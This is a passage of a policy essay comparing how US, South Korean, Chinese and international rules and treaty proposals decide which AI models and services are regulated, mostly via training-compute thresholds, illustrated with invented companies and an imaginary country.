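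The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without a statute, as *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) recounts. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement asserting that federal regulation already pre-empts laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it.

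The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to do this. Its objection is strong, because an agency can sometimes override state law with a binding rule, but only within powers that Congress has given it, and a policy statement isn't a binding rule. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not defer to the Commission's opinion of its own powers. Colorado replaced its law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it, so the question remains untested.

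Industry groups want Congress to settle the matter. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association of technology companies, worried that states would define AI products differently (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). States have hardly diverged on frontier models so far. Even the Utah bill that Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed in 2026 used the common thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The White House still objected to the duties the bill imposed and called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the state senate.

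The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and Trahan may now go ahead with the bill without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no progress on the original bill beyond its referral to two committees. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Several other bipartisan proposals would require audits, testing before release or ways to shut a model down, but Tam notes that none has become law.

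On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, with the full text still to come. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would replace the ban on state duties with "floor preemption", which lets a state law stand if it is more protective than the federal one. States could then keep setting their own boundaries, and a developer near 10²⁶ operations could again face different rules in different states.

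It can be hard to tell which of two laws is more protective. Suppose California lowered its threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ operations but still required no independent audits. Its law would cover more models than the federal one but require less of each large developer. A court might compare the two laws as a whole, or it might compare them duty by duty and let California keep its wider definition only for transparency and incident reports. If Congress instead left the comparison to the Under Secretary, that official would decide whether California could enforce a lower threshold, despite having no power to lower the federal one.

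## South Korea and China, where the executive draws the line

President Biden set the 10²⁶ threshold by executive order, and his successor removed it in a day. South Korea and China also let the executive draw the boundary, but on a more durable legal basis. South Korea's National Assembly passed a statute that leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. China's national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), issued the rules with six other government bodies and applies them through its central and local offices. South Korea starts from the computation used to train a model, while China starts from a service's influence over the public.

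### Korea's three conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The president had signed its implementing decree only the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The Act sets duties for three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must disclose that they use it and label what it produces. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for sensitive tasks such as treating patients or choosing job applicants, must manage its risks and provide for human oversight. Operators of "high-performance" AI, the nearest Korean equivalent of a frontier model, must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

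IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* observes that the Act gives little detail about whom these duties cover. For high-performance AI, the missing detail is in the decree. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the conditions in its comments on a later draft rule:

- Training the AI took a cumulative total of at least 10²⁶ operations.
- Its developer uses the most advanced AI technology to build and operate it.
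- It risks having a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

An AI system must meet all three conditions. The ministry described them similarly when the Act took effect, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). Some English-language accounts, including Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), mention only the first condition, which makes the category look wider than it is. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* also misstates the threshold as a speed in operations per second.

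The first condition is a precise rule, while the other two are broad standards that can only narrow the category. The ministry can leave out a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train but poses little danger, but it can't bring in a dangerous model that took fewer. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold. Alder's small model, which took 4 × 10²⁴ operations including its synthetic data, would therefore stay outside the Korean safety duties even if tests showed it was dangerous.

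### The claim that no model qualifies

The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that officials called these the world's first safety duties for frontier AI. That is doubtful, since the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law had taken effect earlier in January. ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026) reported that Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, told a briefing two days before the Act took effect that no AI in Korea or abroad met the criteria for the duties. He described them as a precaution against much more powerful future AI.

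Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reported a stronger claim by the government, that no model anywhere had reached the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which put Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 above 10²⁶ operations by mid-2025. If those estimates are right, both models must have failed one of the other two conditions.

The government has not made clear how it judges those conditions. The ministry told ZDNet Korea that the 10²⁶ threshold was one factor and not an absolute test, but it had offered no other measure (*"규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'*, 2026). One industry representative accepted that officials would consider several kinds of evidence but did not know how.

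Laws that share a threshold can therefore cover different models. Elm's improved model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, gives Elm duties in both California and the EU. In South Korea the model meets the first condition, but Elm has no safety duties there as long as the ministry maintains that no model qualifies.

Companies that misjudge whether the law covers them face little penalty for now. The government promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. Even after that, the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), and it applies only to a company that ignores an order to correct a breach.

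### What the ministry can add by notice

The Act also lets the ministry issue a binding notice on how companies carry out the safety duties, and the ministry was consulting on a draft in August 2026. The notice can't change the 10²⁶ threshold, but it can change which models reach it.

According to BSA, the draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning. A company may leave out computation that did not "substantially contribute" to the model's actual performance. This exception might cover the failed part of a training run, but the draft does not define "substantially contribute."

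A second undefined term decides who has the duties. Under the draft, a company that substantially changes an AI system, and so brings it into the category, takes on every safety duty for it. Suppose Birch switches its recruitment tool to a model that another developer trained with 9.99 × 10²⁵ operations, and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²³ more. The total is now

9.99 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²³ = 1.001 × 10²⁶ operations.

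If the ministry considered the change substantial and the other two conditions held, Birch would have to assess risks from the original training, about which it knows almost nothing. The original developer, which did 99.8% of the work, would have no safety duties because its own model was below the threshold. The EU's one-third rule for modified models avoids this result. Under BSA's alternative proposal, Birch would be responsible only for risks arising from its own changes.

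BSA also wants the ministry to say whether the duties apply to models or to systems, since hundreds of products can run on one model. It asked the ministry to postpone the notice. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group to study improvements to the Act, and BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still the right test. BSA's members would benefit from a delay, but a notice with better definitions would address much of the complaint without delaying it.

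### Asking whether a system is high-impact

The executive can also expand the category of high-impact AI. The Act lists ten areas of use, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, hiring and loan decisions, and the assessment of school pupils. An eleventh entry lets the president add, by decree, other areas that significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

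Whether an AI system is in a listed area depends on where people use it, not on its owner's industry. In a column published as 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo gives the example of a car parts manufacturer that screens job applicants with AI. The manufacturer's tool is in a listed area even though car parts are not. Under the ministry's guidelines, the company then has to consider how serious the risk is, how often harm could occur, what would happen if the AI malfunctioned and how much a person actually intervenes.

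Article 33 requires a company to make this assessment before it offers the product. If the company can't decide, it may ask the ministry for confirmation through an online form, attaching a description of the product and an outline of the training data. Lee warns that an answer takes considerable time and that the ministry can extend the period, so companies should allow for the delay when they plan a launch. A free support desk gives advice, but its advice doesn't determine whether a system is high-impact. Lee also advises companies that decide they are outside the category to record their reasons, so they can prove they made the assessment.

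Birch would have good reason to ask. Suppose its tool ranks 400 applicants for an employer, and a manager approves the top 20 without reading the other applications. A ministry official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that hiring AI is not high-impact if the personnel department makes the final decision, and the ministry has said that only fully automatic systems qualify. Birch's tool is outside the category by that standard. Lee thinks a manager's approval would hardly be enough to exclude a tool if the manager simply adopts the AI's ranking. The guidelines seem to favour Lee's view because they include a question about real intervention.

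The ministry does not appear to have published the number of confirmation requests it has received, or any of its answers. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reported that the support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labelling. These enquiries show that companies want help with the Act, but they are not evidence that companies use the formal confirmation procedure. Companies may make few confirmation requests as long as officials maintain that hardly anything is high-impact. In January, officials named self-driving vehicles that need no human driver in at least some conditions (Level 4 and above) as the only likely case, according to KBS World's *ICT Ministry Pledges to Implement AI Framework Act*.

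Publishing the ministry's answers would help other companies too. If the ministry explained why it had classified one recruitment tool as high-impact, Birch's competitors could compare their own tools with it. However, the procedure covers only high-impact AI. A developer unsure whether its model uses "the most advanced" technology can consult the support desk, but Article 33 gives it no right to a formal answer.

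### China's test of public influence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to companies or laboratories that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

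The phrase is older than AI chatbots. In 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security required security assessments from internet services of this kind, and gave forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos and live streaming as examples. The rule also covered any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, shows how later rules reused the phrase. From March 2022 it determined which providers of recommendation algorithms had to file them. From January 2023 it also determined who had to file for "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated voices and virtual people, and the duty extended to companies that supply the technology to others.

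When ChatGPT's Chinese competitors appeared, the CAC already had a category and a filing system for them. A chatbot doesn't fit the old examples perfectly, because users don't see each other's conversations. But it can give millions of people the same answer about a political event, which is presumably what concerns the regulator.

None of these rules defines the phrase by number of users, amount of computation or level of capability. Officials have to decide whether a service could influence opinion or bring people together, and a small service might do either. Alder's two models would swap the positions they have in California. The chatbot would have to file if Alder offered it in China, although its model is far below California's threshold. The trading model would be outside the Measures because Alder doesn't offer it to anyone.

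### Filing a service and registering an app

A provider with its own model has to complete a filing, which puts the service on a national record. A company that builds an app or function on a model someone else has filed, for example by calling it through an API, only has to register with the local office of the CAC. A travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its booking app therefore doesn't have to repeat the model developer's filing. The distinction resembles the one between Alder and Birch in EU law, but in China both companies have to identify themselves to the regulator.

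The CAC regularly publishes the numbers. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals to the end of 2025. The figures for 2026 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its second entry, on March and April. The first row and the totals below are calculated from those figures.

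| Period | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January and February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March and April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| Total to April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

Registrations have become more common relative to filings. Local offices registered about one app for every three services filed up to the end of 2024, and about four for every five in the first four months of 2026. More companies seem to be building on existing models instead of filing their own.

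The totals also show that China's category is too broad to single out frontier AI. China alone had 748 filed services by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's worldwide list of models above the EU's threshold had 33 entries in the middle of that year. The Chinese category is a precedent for regulating AI as a service, with a register that includes businesses downstream of the model developer, but legislators who wanted to find the most dangerous models would need a different test.

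### Whether provinces apply the phrase differently

Companies begin both procedures at a local office, so officials in different provinces have to interpret the same unquantified phrase. EU governments were in a similar position under the first NIS Directive, but the provinces belong to one hierarchy and the central CAC can correct them.

Beijing has published the clearest local figures. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reported over 200 filed models in January, 30% of the national total, and 147 registered apps, which would be about 34% of the 435 that MLex gives nationwide. The city also claims 35% of filings and registrations combined, which can't be right on those totals because a combined share has to lie between the two separate ones. The city may have used figures from different dates.

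Many of China's AI companies are in Beijing, so a large share of the national counts doesn't show that its officials interpret the phrase more broadly or approve services more easily. The counts include only completed procedures, not how many applications an office refused, how long it took or how many companies it told not to apply. Unlike many EU governments under the NIS Directive, Chinese provinces have no published thresholds to compare.

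Practice could plausibly differ between provinces. Beijing's government presents its filing numbers as an industrial achievement, next to figures for users and daily traffic, so it has a motive to help its companies through the process. The effects would reach beyond the city, since people all over China can use an online service regardless of which office handled its filing. But no published evidence establishes that one province would file a service that another would consider outside the category.

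### Predictability, speed and ways to object

A Korean developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but a Chinese provider can't calculate its influence on the public that way. In practice, the Chinese boundary may still be easier to predict in ordinary cases. Hundreds of services are on the record, so a company launching a chatbot for the general public would be unwise to assume that it needn't file. It will be less sure whether and when officials will accept the filing. The Korean developer can currently rely on the ministry's statement that nobody qualifies, but it can't tell from that statement which model will be the first to qualify.

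One industry representative complained to ZDNet Korea that Korean companies also have to study the decree, the notices and the guidelines to work out which case applies to them. In November 2026, ten months after the Act took effect, a lawyer at a Seoul event still found it unclear who had which duties, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026).

Both executives can move quickly. South Korea's ministry held a public consultation on the original decree until 22 December 2025, and the decree was in force a month later (The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*). On 21 May 2026 the ministry proposed an amendment on other subjects, such as which groups count as vulnerable, to take effect on 21 July (The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*). A new compute threshold could presumably take the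 same two months, somewhat faster than New York's amendment. The ministry has not yet used this power, and the threshold was still 10²⁶ in August.

But letting the ministry designate a dangerous model below the threshold would probably require changing the Act, not just issuing a decree. Members of the National Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026) in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One of them, from Kim Seong-won and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

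In China, the CAC can change the boundary without amending the rules, because officials can read the phrase more broadly or narrowly from one application to the next. An unannounced change of interpretation is the fastest way to move the boundary in any of these countries, and the hardest for a company to notice. For new kinds of service, however, the CAC has tended to write new rules, most recently in 2026 for AI that imitates human companions.

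Korean companies have more ways to object. They can comment on draft decrees and notices, as BSA did, though with limited success. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties and kept the decree largely as drafted, but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The constitution also lets courts review whether a decree is lawful when a case depends on it. A developer could argue that its model poses no broad and serious risk, and the ministry would have to answer with evidence. The grace period makes an early test case unlikely.

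Chinese companies can sue over some official decisions too, but the Administrative Litigation Law doesn't let them ask the court to review a ministerial rule such as the Interim Measures. They would have to argue that officials had misapplied the phrase to their service. A company with 50,000 users could not point to a threshold it fell below, and it would probably need the same office's cooperation for its next product.

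## International agreements on AI and what each country may decide for itself

South Korea's government could probably change its compute threshold in two months, but the new threshold would not apply to a developer that trains and sells its models abroad. An international agreement can cover such developers if the countries writing it decide how much of the category to define jointly and how much to leave to each government.

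The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it leaves many decisions to governments. It covers any AI system whose development or use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which can include chatbots and programs that rank job applicants. It has no compute threshold and no special category for frontier models.

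### What Article 3 lets a country choose

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks of AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare how it will do so. It can apply Chapters II to VI, which contain the convention's principles, legal remedies and rules on managing risk, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which the article doesn't list. A party makes this declaration when it signs or ratifies, and can amend it at any time.

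Suppose Birch sells its recruitment tool to a city council and a supermarket chain in each of two countries, Norway and Ukraine, and both countries have ratified the convention. Both city councils must use the tool in line with the convention. The Norwegian supermarket must too, because Norway has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. Ukraine has chosen other measures without saying what they are, so the Ukrainian supermarket's duties depend on Ukrainian law.

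The convention does not cover national security activities. According to the European Commission's proposal for ratifying it, reproduced by EU Monitor, these activities must still respect international human rights law.

The negotiations took two years and included the EU and 11 countries outside the Council of Europe, among them the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The legal scholar Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this setting shaped how the treaty deals with public and private actors. The choice in Article 3 allowed both the EU, whose AI Act binds companies directly, and the United States, which has no comparable federal law, to sign on the first day.

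The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the treaty but regretted that it did not cover companies and public bodies equally. *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, by the advocacy group CAIDP, describes this as a potentially significant loophole. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) records that the Assembly also thought companies' voluntary principles were no substitute for law, and that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had raised concerns about the treaty's scope and clarity two months before its adoption. Despite these objections, the division in Article 3 is the same in the final text as in the draft the Assembly examined.

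Governments have viewed the compromise more favorably. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, told Meta.mk that he particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system and institutions, which he considered essential to implementing the treaty. His government has not yet declared how it will use that freedom.

### One ratification in two years

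In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Fifteen were members of the Council of Europe, and the others were the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China and South Korea had not signed. Only the EU had ratified the convention, 20 months after signing it. Ratification followed a European Parliament vote of 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua.

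The convention therefore isn't in force. According to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU is not a member of the Council, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member countries. If the last one came on 10 March 2027, the convention would take effect on 1 July.

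Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have made declarations about companies. The EU will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so its commitment depends on a law it can amend by itself. About ten weeks after the EU ratified the treaty, an amendment postponing the Act's rules on hiring tools until December 2027 took effect without requiring any other signatory's consent.

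The other 18 signatories can wait to make their declarations until they ratify. The United States is the most important of them for frontier AI. A US administration that prefers voluntary safeguards could declare that it is taking other appropriate measures and point to its voluntary tests of new models.

### A developer moves to Ruritania

Elm, the invented developer from the American examples, plans to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It moves its staff and computers to Ruritania, an imaginary country whose AI law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose the convention is in force and Ruritania has ratified it, declaring that its "other appropriate measures" are a voluntary code for developers of models below the threshold.

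Other parties could complain that a voluntary code doesn't address the risks. But the convention sets no minimum threshold that Ruritania has failed to meet, and its oversight relies on reports and meetings of the parties, with no trade penalty. The convention would not stop Elm from moving or from training the model.

If Elm offers the model in the EU, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, wherever Elm trained it. Europeans would get that protection from the EU's own law and the size of its market. A small country whose citizens use the same model could pass a similar law, but Elm might stop offering the model there. Neither law would help if someone stole the model from a badly guarded data centre in Ruritania.

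### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a way to discourage such a move. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would develop minimum standards with national regulators and then certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The proposal excludes systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

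The design borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and from the UN agencies for shipping and civil aviation. The aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. American officials can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if they find that the country falls short of the agency's standards. Similarly, certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

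Trager and colleagues suggest an example standard that would require licences for frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, companies that train models above a certain scale, and data centres with more than 1,000 high-end chips. Each government could choose its own legal mechanism, so Ruritania could use a statute, a decree or a new agency. But Ruritania's threshold of 10²⁷ operations would exclude Elm's model, which was trained with 300 times as many operations as the example threshold, so the IAIO would refuse the certificate.

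Elm would then lose its customers in certified countries and struggle to buy new chips. This is a deterrent only if most large markets take part and Elm needs foreign customers, unlike Alder with its trading model. Elm could also publish the model for anyone to download. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. The chips Elm already has in Ruritania would also keep working.

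Certification would also have to measure what a country does, not just what its laws require. FATF publishes its ratings, yet only about a third of the countries assessed by 2026 had good ratings for their crypto rules.

Governments may not want to enforce a trade ban that costs them money. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest an optional, stricter version that certifies a country only if it writes the trade restrictions into its own law. A government that wanted to keep buying from Elm would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. They warn that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

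The IAIO would have to adjust its compute threshold as algorithms improve, but the countries that know most about those improvements have reasons to keep them secret. If an American laboratory found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the IAIO should lower its threshold, but explaining why might reveal the method to rivals. The US government could recommend a lower threshold without giving its reasons, though other countries might be less willing to accept it. Regulators could also estimate algorithmic progress from how much computation models use and how well they perform, without learning the method.

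### Thresholds written into a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that includes numerical limits on AI training in its text. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers current AI development likely to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the limits start well below the amount used for the largest existing models.

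| Training computation | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

Trager and colleagues would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, while this draft would forbid them. Even the small model behind Alder's chatbot, at 2 × 10²⁴, would be illegal to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them. The treaty body could allow larger training runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

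The draft also leaves governments less room to interpret its terms. It specifies how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, and it presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

A Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, could propose new thresholds without an amendment to the treaty. An Executive Council would supervise it. The Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and either could veto a change. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

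Amendments to the articles themselves would also need the agreement of every Council member. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Under these rules, the two powers could change the numbers quickly by agreement, but any change would be nearly impossible without it.

The draft would need frequent changes if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary computers. They would therefore also ban research into more efficient ways of training general models, although they dislike this restriction.

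If Ruritania joined this treaty, it could not keep its threshold of 10²⁷, and Elm's planned run would be illegal there too. If Ruritania stayed out, Elm would have trouble getting its chips into the country, because the treaty body has to approve every transfer of AI chips and would normally refuse one to a non-member. Members would also keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 600 years to finish Elm's run.

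Ruritania would be harder to deal with if it already had large data centres or made its own chips. Members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Such threats would do little to deter a country with nuclear weapons. The Council would review each attack, but its decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

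Leaving the treaty would not free Ruritania either, because it would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for their agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

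### How much countries should decide for themselves

Filkov argues for discretion because countries have different laws and institutions, so identical measures would not work equally well everywhere. Trager and colleagues also argue for letting governments choose how to meet a common standard. They say this respects national sovereignty and allows a faster response to breaches, since national regulators can act sooner than an international body that has to refer a breach to the UN Security Council. It also keeps foreign inspectors, who might pass on technical secrets, out of the leading laboratories.

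National officials may notice risks that shared rules leave out. Some, for example, added data centres to their lists of essential services years before the EU did. But officials need expertise to notice such risks, and many countries could not afford a regulator able to test frontier models. The IAIO would therefore offer to monitor companies for governments that asked.

Giving countries discretion should also persuade more of them to take part, but the convention's record supports this only weakly. The United States, Japan and Israel might not have signed a treaty that automatically applied all its obligations to companies. Even with this flexibility, however, the convention has 21 signatories after two years and is still not in force. The MIRI draft allows far less discretion and has no signatories, but it is a research proposal that no government has put forward for negotiation.

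Scher and colleagues oppose giving countries discretion over the most dangerous systems because superintelligence built in any country would threaten people in all of them. If they are right, people everywhere are only as protected as the loosest national definition allows, and a single country's noncompliance can defeat a treaty that 190 others obey. Trager and colleagues share part of this concern, but their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They point out that someone could use AI to design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, and that governments competing for AI companies could weaken their rules in a "race to the bottom".

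The strength of this objection depends on who is harmed. If Ruritania has weak rules on hiring software, the people who suffer are mostly job applicants in Ruritania, who can press their own government to change the rules. If it has weak rules on a model that can help design a pathogen, people in Norway are also in danger, but they can't vote in Ruritania. The case for national choice is therefore good for hiring software but much weaker for deciding which highly capable models need safeguards.

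Uniform rules are also risky, because a mistake in a common threshold affects every country. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. Under their draft, a country that considered the limit needlessly strict could only try to persuade the United States and China to relax it, or leave and give up its chips. Trager and colleagues would let groups of allied countries adopt stricter standards among themselves, above a common minimum. That minimum would still need a threshold low enough to cover Elm's model, and Ruritania would have a strong reason to argue for a higher one.
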